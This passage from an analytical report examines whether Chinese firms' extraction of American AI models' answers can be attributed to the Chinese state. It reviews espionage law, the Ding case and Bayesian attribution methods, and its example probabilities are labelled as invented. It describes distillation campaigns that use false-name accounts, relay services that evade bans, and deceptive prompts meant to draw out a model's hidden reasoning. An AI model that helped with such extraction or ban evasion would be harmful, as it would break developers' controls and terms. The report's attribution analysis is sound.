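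Evidence of an order to extract a model would be a contract, message or grant document in which an official asked a company to collect an American model's answers. A document that only set a goal, such as matching GPT-5, would not be enough. As with i-Soon's contracts, evidence of an order would most likely come from an insider or an intelligence agency, and the American developer could not find it in its own records.

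In a model extraction case, the officers in command would be the officials who chose the prompts, opened the accounts or supervised the engineers collecting the answers. An official who registered a batch of Claude accounts for a company would be doing what Ding did with the web addresses. The developer might find part of this evidence, such as a ministry employee's phone number on an account. It would still have to rule out that the employee was using Claude for unrelated work, or that an impostor had registered the account with the employee's details.

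As evidence of payment, an investigator would look for state money set aside for the accounts, the relay service or the answers. A general research grant would not be enough, even if the company spent some of it on Claude. Some relay resellers save their customers' conversations and offer them to model makers, which resembles i-Soon's speculative business. A state laboratory that bought such a collection would have paid for extracted answers without ordering their extraction. Bank records or the reseller's books could show whether the laboratory placed its order before the reseller began collecting.

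Delivery to the state is harder to interpret for AI models than for stolen emails, because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. An army laboratory that runs a public DeepSeek model has received nothing that the public could not also get. Delivery would be much stronger evidence if the company had given the laboratory the raw answers it collected from Claude, or a private model trained on them. An American developer could help to identify such answers by comparing them with its own logs.

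In model extraction, the equivalent of a target without commercial value would be a skill that few paying customers want, such as analysing the signals of foreign warships. American developers are best placed to notice attempts to extract such skills, because relay services have to pass on the prompts even when they hide the customer. But a company hoping for a military contract might collect those skills before anyone asked, just as i-Soon hacked victims before it had a buyer. The prompts would therefore give investigators a reason to look for a contract, and whether it predated the extraction would matter as much as its contents.

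## Proving benefit to a foreign state in AI theft trials

Most of the hackers American prosecutors have charged never came to court, but several people accused of stealing technology for China have stood trial. The most important of these cases for AI is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government.

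### Two offences in one law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 protects trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Section 1832, on ordinary theft, requires that the thief intend to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. Section 1831, on economic espionage, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary theft.

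An instrumentality is any organisation "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) contrasts this with the law on sovereign immunity, where courts have required direct majority ownership by the state. A Chinese company's ties to the state can therefore be close enough to support an espionage charge without entitling the company to immunity from it.

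Section 1831 does not require proof that a government ordered the theft. Ding argued before the trial that the charge could not stand because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute's text requires no such involvement. Chhabria also held that the thief need not have passed the secrets on, and that the benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

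The offence depends on what the thief intended or knew, so a person can commit it to benefit a government that is unaware of the theft. A conviction therefore does not establish whether the state was involved, or how much. An order from the state would still be strong evidence for the charge, because someone who steals a secret at a ministry's request knows that the ministry wants it.

### The case against Linwei Ding

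Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets about how Google designs and organises the chips in the supercomputers that train its AI models.

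In June 2022 the head of a young Chinese technology company sent Ding emails indicating that Ding would become its chief technology officer. Ding owned 20 percent of the company's stock and spent five months in China meeting investors. He then founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and told investors that it could replicate Google's supercomputing technology. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors alleged Ding had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while Ding was in China.

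That evidence supports theft for a private business. To connect the theft to the Chinese government, prosecutors relied mainly on what Ding planned to do with Zhisuan. An internal memo described marketing Zhisuan's services to public universities and city governments. Presentations to investors cited national policies that favour AI. In late 2023 Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international standard of computing power. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding intended to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

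The defence replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and that prosecutors were asking jurors to speculate about what he would have done. It also argued that the documents were not secret, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven for each offence.

### Why the espionage verdicts did not survive

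The main problem was timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence of plans involving the state came from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan from the beginning. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was certainly courting state bodies. But they had not argued at trial that the download was a theft, and the judge would not let them add that claim afterwards.

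In August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but let the theft convictions stand. Chhabria wrote in the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give officials the secrets. The evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding intended to "make money off the Chinese government".

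That last distinction is less clear than it sounds. A government that buys a useful computing service normally benefits from it, and in 2025 Chhabria had accepted Ding's plan to serve public bodies as a sufficient allegation of intent. The timing probably hurt the prosecution more than the profit motive did. Chhabria had been more sceptical in 2025 that Ding meant to advance Beijing's AI goals, and had warned prosecutors that they had to prove a benefit to China's government, not just to the country.

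Ding was acquitted of economic espionage because prosecutors failed to prove he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says they failed to prove he was "working for China", which is more than the law requires. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP calls the case the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage, which is no longer correct. Toner told senators the same month that Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which remains true because the Act also covers theft.

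On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. As of October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. By then the State Department had sanctioned Zhisuan under a law on trade-secret theft that does not require proof of a state's role.

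### What convicted Liew and not Jin

Three earlier defendants help to show what was missing from the case against Ding.

| Defendant | Technology | Evidence of a link to the state | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanjuan Jin | Motorola's mobile communications | Work for a supplier to the Chinese army, and army documents in Jin's luggage | Acquitted, 2012 |
| Walter Liew | DuPont's process for making a white pigment | Contracts with state-owned companies for that process | Convicted, 2014 |
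| Yanjun Xu | Aircraft engines | Xu was a state security officer | Convicted, 2021 |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI supercomputers | Plans to work with public bodies, documented after the copying | Convicted by a jury and acquitted by the judge, 2026 |

In February 2007 customs officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport stopped Jin, a Motorola software engineer, with a one-way ticket to Beijing and more than 1,000 Motorola documents. She was also carrying Chinese military documents about communications projects. While on sick leave from Motorola, she had worked for Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that supplied the army. Her link to the state looks stronger than Ding's, but the judge, who tried the case without a jury, found too little proof that she intended or knew that taking Motorola's technology would benefit the Chinese government. The military documents showed what Sun Kaisens did for the army,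 but not that the army would get anything from the Motorola files. The judge convicted Jin of theft and sentenced her to four years in prison.

In Liew's case, his contracts connected the stolen technology to the state. Liew, an engineer in California, recruited former DuPont employees and used their knowledge of the company's titanium dioxide process, which Chinese companies had failed to match. Between 1998 and 2011 he signed contracts worth roughly $28 million to supply the technology to companies in the state-owned Pangang group. Prosecutors also had a letter in which Liew described a banquet that a senior Chinese official gave for him in 1991, and a list of technologies the government wanted, which he received soon afterwards. A jury convicted him of eight counts under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for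 Economic Espionage*, and the court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The contracts would have been enough to prove benefit to a foreign state, even without the banquet. Liew knew that a state-owned group was paying for the process, and the group counted as an instrumentality whether or not anyone in Beijing had told it to buy. The letter is more useful for assessing state direction because it describes officials asking for a technology before the theft. However, a list of wanted technologies does not show that officials told anyone to steal them from DuPont.

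Prosecutors also charged Pangang, the first Chinese state-owned company to face charges under the Act. After more than a decade of disputes over procedure and immunity, the trial began on 7 July 2026. Within a week the Justice Department permanently dropped the case without giving a reason. Liew's conviction therefore remains the best-tested account of the scheme, but it concerns what Liew knew. No jury decided what Pangang's managers or their superiors had ordered.

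Xu's case comes closest to proof of direction. He was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, and the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* describes him as the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. Xu had invited an engineer from GE Aviation to China, then asked for specific technical information and a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. Prosecutors had these requests and knew who had sent them, but they had no similar evidence in Ding's case.

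### Cases that avoid the question of the state

Prosecutors can often get a prison sentence without proving anything about a government. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, took more than 3,600 files, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches. Like Ding, he had applied to Chinese talent programmes. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft, and the US Department of Justice announced a sentence of 46 months, almost four times as long as Ding's. Gong's plea does not rule out government involvement, because prosecutors did not need to establish whether there was any.

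South Korean and Taiwanese laws make the foreign state's role less important to a prosecution. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip process to CXMT, a Chinese company founded with money from the city government of Hefei. Korean law punishes people who send "national core technology" abroad for use there, so the prosecutors don't have to prove what Hefei's officials knew or wanted.

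Taiwan's National Security Act has one offence for stealing core technology on behalf of a foreign power and another, with a lower penalty, for stealing it to use abroad. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three engineers under the second offence, accusing them of taking secrets about 2-nanometre chips from TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier that wanted more of TSMC's business. A national security charge under the second offence is not evidence that a foreign government took part.

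### When prosecutors mistook ties for guilt

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme for prosecuting economic espionage and related crimes. In a number of cases that involved no stolen secrets, prosecutors charged academics with hiding posts or grants at Chinese institutions. The American Institute of Physics reports that the department saw such concealment as part of a systematic effort by the Chinese government to exploit American research.

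Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to stand trial. NASA may not fund joint work with Chinese institutions, and prosecutors accused Hu of defrauding the agency by concealing a position at a university in Beijing. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the FBI had watched Hu for two years after he refused to spy for the United States. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 the judge found no evidence that Hu intended to deceive NASA and acquitted him. Some of the government's evidence showed that he had made no effort to hide his work in China.

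The problem predated the programme. In 2015 prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, of sending colleagues in China the design of a restricted laboratory device. They dropped the charges after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device. BC Law Magazine's *The China Syndrome* (2017) describes a small group of defence lawyers with a growing number of Chinese American clients facing similar charges.

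The department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said a review had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but the programme had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard to cases involving China. Ding's judge, Chhabria, had a similar worry three years later. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage charges if the case had involved another country.

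These failures don't discredit every China case, and Xu was convicted in the same period. But they show how an investigator who expects to find state involvement can mistake ordinary contacts for evidence of it. Hu did hold a post in Beijing, and Xi did send emails to China, but the investigators were wrong about what Hu intended and what Xi had sent. An analyst studying an AI company can make the same mistake about a founder's former teacher or an engineer's talent grant.

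### Whether prosecutors could charge distillation under the Act

The House Select Committee's April report recommends treating adversarial distillation as industrial espionage and sending suitable cases to the Justice Department. It concedes that existing law "does not always reach cleanly" some of the conduct the report describes as stealing. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets at all.

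A single answer from a model is hardly a secret, because developers sell such answers to customers. Trade-secret law also generally allows a competitor to buy a product and work out how it was made.

Prosecutors would reply that the extractors did not buy the product honestly. The Act covers secrets obtained by fraud or deception, and using thousands of accounts under false names could qualify. Prosecutors would still have to identify a secret that the extractors obtained through that fraud, and there are three main candidates.

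A model's hidden reasoning is the best candidate for a trade secret, because a campaign that uses deceptive prompts to make the model output it obtains something the developer was trying to protect. A defendant could answer that the developer's own product produced it in response to a question.

Toner thinks distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. This argument would fit a case where an extractor got a model to reproduce examples that the model's developer had written for training. It fits ordinary answers less well, because they are new text and may not resemble anything in the training data.

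The third candidate is the whole collection of answers. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a civil case, a competitor had used a program to collect millions of life insurance quotes from Compulife's public website. A federal appeals court held that the database could still be a trade secret although each quote was public, because no person could have gathered so many by hand. An AI developer could make the same argument about the millions of exchanges in an extraction campaign. But Compulife's database existed before anyone copied it, while a model generates each answer on request, so the extractor's collection is not a copy of anything the developer had stored.

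To prove economic espionage, prosecutors would then have to show that the engineers intended or knew, when they collected the answers, that a government or its instrumentality would benefit. That proof was missing in Ding's case, which suggests that China's general enthusiasm for AI would probably not be enough. A contract with the army would help prosecutors only if the company was already pursuing it during the extraction.

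The charge would be easier to prove if the company was an instrumentality and its engineers knew of its ties to the state. China Mobile's small stake in DeepSeek is far from substantial ownership. Prosecutors might try to apply the vaguer word "sponsored" to a company that depended heavily on subsidies.

Prosecutors could easily prove a benefit to a foreign government in a case against the Chinese military researchers who distilled American models, because the researchers work for one. Proving that they took a trade secret would be harder, since the summaries that one army unit collected from GPT-3.5 were ordinary answers from a model that OpenAI had offered to the public.

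## Weighing the evidence when there is no proof

Prosecutors had Linwei Ding's files, emails and business plans, and still could not prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. An analyst looking at an extraction campaign usually has only a developer's summary of its logs, some company filings and officials' public actions. This evidence can make one explanation more probable than another, but it cannot prove that an official gave an order.

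### From log files to a government's role

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a judgement that investigators make at three levels. At the technical level, they ask how an intrusion worked. At the operational level, they combine the technical findings with other information to explain what kind of operation it was and who could have run it. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. Log files may show how a hacker got in, but investigators can only work out a motive by forming and testing hypotheses.

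In an extraction case, the technical question is which accounts collected which answers, the operational question is which company ran them, and the strategic question is whether an official asked for the campaign. Readers who have just seen exact figures for accounts and exchanges may give the same trust to a claim about Beijing's role, although that claim depends on different evidence.

Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example of how investigators can fill a gap in the evidence with an assumption. In 2012 an attack disabled 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and a group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility. If the Saudi government discovered that the group was a handful of Saudi Shia activists, investigators prejudiced against Shia activists might conclude that Iran had given them the task, even if the evidence did not support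 a link to Iran. An analyst who learns that extractors work for a Chinese company can make the same mistake by assuming that the Chinese government directs them.

Strategic questions also require more kinds of sources. After hackers broke into the US Defense Department and other agencies in a campaign discovered in 1998, investigators added intercepted communications and human sources to the digital traces. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Together, these sources let them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI company has few such sources, so its statements about a government deserve less weight than its statements about its own customers.

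### Making the explanations compete

Analysts often start with the explanation they find most plausible and check whether the evidence fits. It usually does, because much of the same evidence would fit the other explanations too. The best-known remedy comes from Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts. One chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes a procedure in eight steps:

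1. List all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each item fits each explanation.
4. Reword or combine explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
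5. Compare the explanations by trying to disprove them.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

People most often skip the third step. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but fits too many illnesses to identify one. A Party committee inside an AI company is weak evidence in this sense, because the company could have one whether officials ordered it to copy Claude or knew nothing about the copying.

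If a private company did the copying, four explanations remain: the state directed it, encouraged it, tolerated it or was unaware of it. An analyst with no evidence to distinguish encouragement from toleration can combine the two. Heuer distinguishes an unproven explanation from a disproved one, and a well-hidden order would leave little evidence. Direction should therefore stay on the list even if no evidence supports it, though keeping it there does not make it more likely.

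The fifth step has two weaknesses. Heuer suggests that the explanation with the fewest items of evidence against it is probably right, but calls this only a rough ranking because some items matter more than others. Counting items also ignores how likely each explanation was before anyone looked at the evidence. To help with the unequal weights, Heuer suggests asking, for each cell of the table, how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can then combine those probabilities with how likely each explanation was beforehand.

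### A worked example with invented numbers

Imagine a Chinese company that spent several months extracting an American model's answers. Investigators are sure the company did it, and want to know what part the state played at the time. **Every probability in this example and its variations is invented, and none is an estimate about a real company.**

The analyst starts with a prior, the probability of each explanation before considering the new evidence. For each item of evidence, the analyst then estimates a likelihood, the chance of seeing that item if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule combines them:

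new probability = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood for all four explanations)

The result becomes the prior for the next item.

| All figures invented | Directed | Encouraged | Tolerated | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior** | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Likelihood: traffic crosses state-owned carriers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Result** | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
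| Likelihood: several rival companies copy at once | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Result** | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Likelihood: no enforcement for a year after public accusations | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Result** | 12.5% | 37.5% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Likelihood: authenticated ministry contract for extracted data | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| **Result** | 84.0% | 12.6% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The company's traffic would almost certainly cross the carriers' networks under any of the explanations, so its presence there does not change their probabilities. Rivals facing the same prices and chip shortage would copy at the same time even without coordination, so the simultaneous copying makes state encouragement only slightly more probable and leaves the probability of state direction unchanged at 10 percent.

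The lack of enforcement has more effect. For direction, the analyst multiplies 0.10 by 0.9 to get 0.09. The corresponding products are 0.27 for encouragement, 0.32 for toleration and 0.04 for unawareness. The four add up to 0.72, so the probability of direction is 0.09 divided by 0.72, or 12.5 percent. If encouragement means that officials knew about the act they were rewarding, the probability that the state knew is the sum of the first three columns, about 94 percent. The analyst can therefore be fairly sure that the state knew while putting the odds at seven to one against an order.

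Then an investigator obtains a contract in which a ministry pays the company for extracted data, and experts authenticate it. The likelihood of obtaining such a contract under direction is only 0.2, because most orders would never come to light. But that is 20 times the likelihood under encouragement, where the ministry might have bought data that the company had already collected. It is 100 times the likelihood under the other two explanations, where the contract would have to be a forgery that fooled the experts or concern some other data. These ratios raise the probability of direction to 84 percent.

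Heuer's sixth step is to test the numbers that matter most. If the contract does not make clear whether the ministry ordered the data before the company collected it, the analyst might raise the contract's likelihood under encouragement from 0.01 to 0.05. The probability of direction is then only 56 percent. The 94 percent probability that the state knew at the time depends heavily on the 0.2 in the enforcement row. A government that first heard of the extraction from the accusers might do nothing because it did not believe them, or because it liked the result. Changing the 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the probability of state knowledge to 85 percent.

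### How much depends on the starting point

Another analyst might reasonably start with a different prior for state direction. The next table varies that prior but keeps the same invented likelihoods and the same proportions among the other three explanations.

| Prior for direction (invented) | After the first three items | After the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 32% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 84% |
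| 30% | 36% | 95% |
| 50% | 56% | 98% |

The first three items barely change any analyst's estimate. When two analysts disagree about state direction on evidence like this, it is mostly because they started with different beliefs, and more evidence of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement. The contract raises every analyst's estimate substantially, but the most sceptical analyst still thinks direction is less likely than not.

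The conclusion about whether the state knew also depends on the prior. An analyst who starts with a 30 percent chance that the state knew ends with a 71 percent chance, which is a large increase but still far below 94 percent.

An analyst can't base the prior on a count of similar cases, because nobody has a set of extraction campaigns in which the state's role is known. Prosecuted hacking cases are a poor substitute, because the authorities are more likely to pursue a case when they suspect a foreign government. Canfil proposes assessing how inclined a state is to delegate work to private groups, to correct for false positives from technical attribution. This gives the analyst some basis for a prior, but a state that often delegates hacking may have little need to delegate copying that companies already do for profit.

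Rid and Buchanan object to calculations like this, arguing that no formula can replace skilled judgement and that the false precision of formal models can hide a lack of insight. The objection is fair if someone publishes the 12.5 percent as a finding. The calculation is more useful as a check on an argument, because anyone who disagrees with the result has to say which number is wrong.

### Common errors

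The arithmetic is valid only if each item adds something new. Suppose a newspaper quotes an anonymous official who says that a ministry ordered the extraction, and suppose such a report is three times as likely if there was an order as if there was not (again, an invented ratio). An analyst who had put the probability of an order at 12.5 percent should raise it to 30 percent. If two more newspapers carry the claim and the analyst counts each as new evidence, the estimate rises to 79 percent. That would be correct if the newspapers spoke to three officials with independent knowledge of the order. If they all spoke to the same official, or the later two copied the first report, the estimate should have stayed at 30 percent. Likewise, a company's blog post, the news stories about it and a senator's letter citing those stories count as one source for whatever the company saw.

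The same problem can occur without any copying. A company's success may attract a state investor, win it a state customer and get its founder a meeting with a minister. An analyst who treats these as independent signs of state control and multiplies their weights counts that success three times.

Another error is to treat a state's benefit from a firm's actions as evidence that the state directed them. Beijing is about as likely to gain from cheap, capable models under every hypothesis, so the gain does not help to choose between them. People make this error partly because they tend to see a foreign government's actions as centrally planned, even when they result from accidents, misunderstandings or rivalry between offices.

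A lack of evidence for a state order does not prove that the order exists or that it doesn't. It cannot make an order more likely, because without an order there would be nothing to leak. Bayes' rule can show how much less likely it makes one. If a Chinese order had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden (an invented figure), a search that found nothing would lower the probability of state direction from 12.5 to 11.4 percent. If the chance were 30 percent, which might suit an American order, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. Both calculations assume that somebody actually searched.

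The analyst should ask whether an interested source would have said the same thing if it were untrue. Heuer illustrates this with an imaginary assessment of whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about his intentions fits every hypothesis, since he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and never carry it out. A Chinese ministry's denial that it directed a company has little value for the same reason, as does an unsupported suggestion of Beijing's involvement from an American developer that wants tighter chip controls. Records that an outsider can check are worth more, whoever supplies them, as are admissions that hurt the source's own case.

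### Putting the result into words

An analyst who has reached a judgement still has to convey it to people who did not see the work. American intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203 from the office that oversees them. It assigns a range to each expression of probability:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
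| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, "likely" means a 20 to 45 percent chance that the statement is false. If the three agencies behind the September advisory used this scale, they allowed for that much doubt when they described the Chinese government's awareness as likely.

The directive separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in that judgement, which depends on factors such as the amount and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent, while someone who has only glanced at a strange coin might give the same figure with low confidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood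 in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

Before the contract appeared, the analyst in the invented example could have written: "It is very unlikely that the state directed the extraction. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have seen none of the company's communications with officials." The directive also tells analysts to separate information from assumptions, describe their sources' possible motives and bias, and discuss plausible alternatives. The analyst should therefore tell readers that the 10 percent prior was an assumption and that the contract's wording would matter.

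Congress pushed the agencies towards such rules after the attacks of September 2001 and the search for weapons in Iraq. The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. The rules have had a mixed reception. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, and finds it restrictive and cumbersome. The same writer takes "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30 percent of the time, which matches no row of the scale.

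Without agreed ranges, probability words cause serious misunderstandings. In 1961 American military planners put the chance of success for an invasion of Cuba at about 30 percent, but their written report to President Kennedy called it a "fair chance", which he took as encouraging. In a later experiment, an analyst who had written in an article that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" put the chance at about 30 percent, while a colleague who had helped with the article put it at about 80 percent. When researchers asked 23 NATO officers to turn such phrases into percentages, the officers broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most others.

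Readers tend to interpret a vague word to fit what they already believe. Someone convinced that Beijing controls every Chinese company may read "likely" as "certainly", and someone who distrusts American agencies may read it as "we have no idea". Printing a probability range beside the word, as in "likely (55 to 80 percent)", makes both misreadings harder.

### How accurate such judgements are

The largest public test of national security officials' judgement gives reason for caution. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials considered 90 percent likely were true about 57 percent of the time. When they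 chose "almost certain", they were wrong 32 percent of the time. About two-thirds of the officials scored would have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

The officials also leaned towards believing whatever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent at most, but across 280 questions of this kind, the sums averaged 110 percent. An official asked only "How likely is it that Beijing directed this company?" will probably overestimate the chance. Asking for the probabilities of all four explanations at once, and requiring them to add up to 100 percent, should reduce the problem.

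Professional analysts writing finished reports did much better in an earlier study. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that 94 percent fell on the correct side of even odds. The analysts were somewhat underconfident, especially on difficult and important questions. The results are compatible because Friedman measured quick survey answers, while the Canadian analysts were writing for policymakers and had reason to be careful. An analyst's first impression of who is behind a campaign probably resembles the survey answers more than the reports.

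It is less clear that Heuer's method improves accuracy. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compared analysts recently trained in the method with untrained colleagues. When assigning probabilities to hypotheses, the trained group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less consistent with one another. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how fifty analysts in the same experiment had used the information. Those using the method were less likely to take account of base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. This is not very surprising, because the matrix has no obvious place for a prior. The matrix also encourages analysts to treat related items of evidence as separate. The method is still a good way to make sure that nobody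 forgets an explanation, but the count of items for and against should not decide the answer.

A simple warning seems to help more. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They then made more cautious and more accurate judgements than the other officials. It is unknown whether the improvement lasts, because each official took only one survey.

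Judgements about state direction are harder to improve through practice because analysts seldom learn whether they were right. Mandel and Barnes could score the forecasts they studied only when the outcome was clear, so they excluded about a fifth of the numerical ones. The closest thing to a test for state direction would be to give analysts the evidence that existed before the files of a hacking contractor such as i-Soon leaked, ask them which break-ins the state had ordered, and compare their answers with the leaked contracts.

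## Checking the public claims about Chinese distillation

Between April and November 2026, American officials, two congressional committees, a think tank and Reuters journalists published claims about Chinese companies and American models. Many of these claims rely on disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in February, so they do not independently confirm each other. The claims also differ on the alleged role of the Chinese government, and their wording is often stronger than the published evidence supports.

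### The House committee's April report

The House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* on 16 April 2026. Most of the report concerns chips and the machines that make them, but the committee also found that China extracts American models' capabilities "through industrial-scale fraud". The committee called this conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed".

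The developers' disclosures support the word "systematic". "State-adjacent" means only some closeness to the state, and "strategically directed" doesn't specify who directed the campaign. A company's own managers can direct a campaign, and the committee did not identify any official, ministry or order.

The committee's main argument for a state role is that the relay services it examined send their traffic over networks run by two state-owned carriers, China Telecom and China Unicom. It cited the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, which in 2021 and 2022 withdrew the two carriers' permission to operate in the United States. The FCC had judged China Telecom "highly likely to be forced to comply with Chinese government requests". From this and China's intelligence law, the committee concluded that bodies answerable to the Chinese state can access every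 prompt and answer on these networks, and that the networks funnel useful data "directly to Chinese labs".

The sourcing for this argument is thin. The committee's sources for the routes were the relay services' web pages and hosting companies' descriptions of their lines into China. Those pages show what connection a service advertises, but not what its customers send. The FCC's ruling was about what Beijing could make the carriers do, so it is evidence of capacity. Requests to an AI model normally travel encrypted, so a carrier can see which computers are exchanging data, when and how much, but not the prompts. The relay service can read the prompts, and the authorities could demand them from it whichever carrier it used. The committee gave no evidence that a carrier had passed anything to an AI company, and a company that pays a relay service for answers already gets them from that service.

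Even if the carriers could read everything, ordinary customers' requests cross the same networks, so the route does not show who started a campaign.

The committee's material on the relay trade was better evidence, although the committee gave it less emphasis. A service called CloseAI advertises "model distillation training", seeks users whom American platforms have repeatedly banned, and lists a "ban cost" among its charges. Another, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller operators and handles over $1 million worth of model use a day. Officials could find this trade with a web search, and the Ministry of State Security's warning in June shows that one ministry knew about it. This supports the claim that the state tolerated relay services in general, despite occasional police action, but not the claim that it knew which companies were buying answers to train on. The committee reports that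 CloseAI's customers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading public universities, but it took the list from CloseAI's own website.

### The White House memo and the State Department cable

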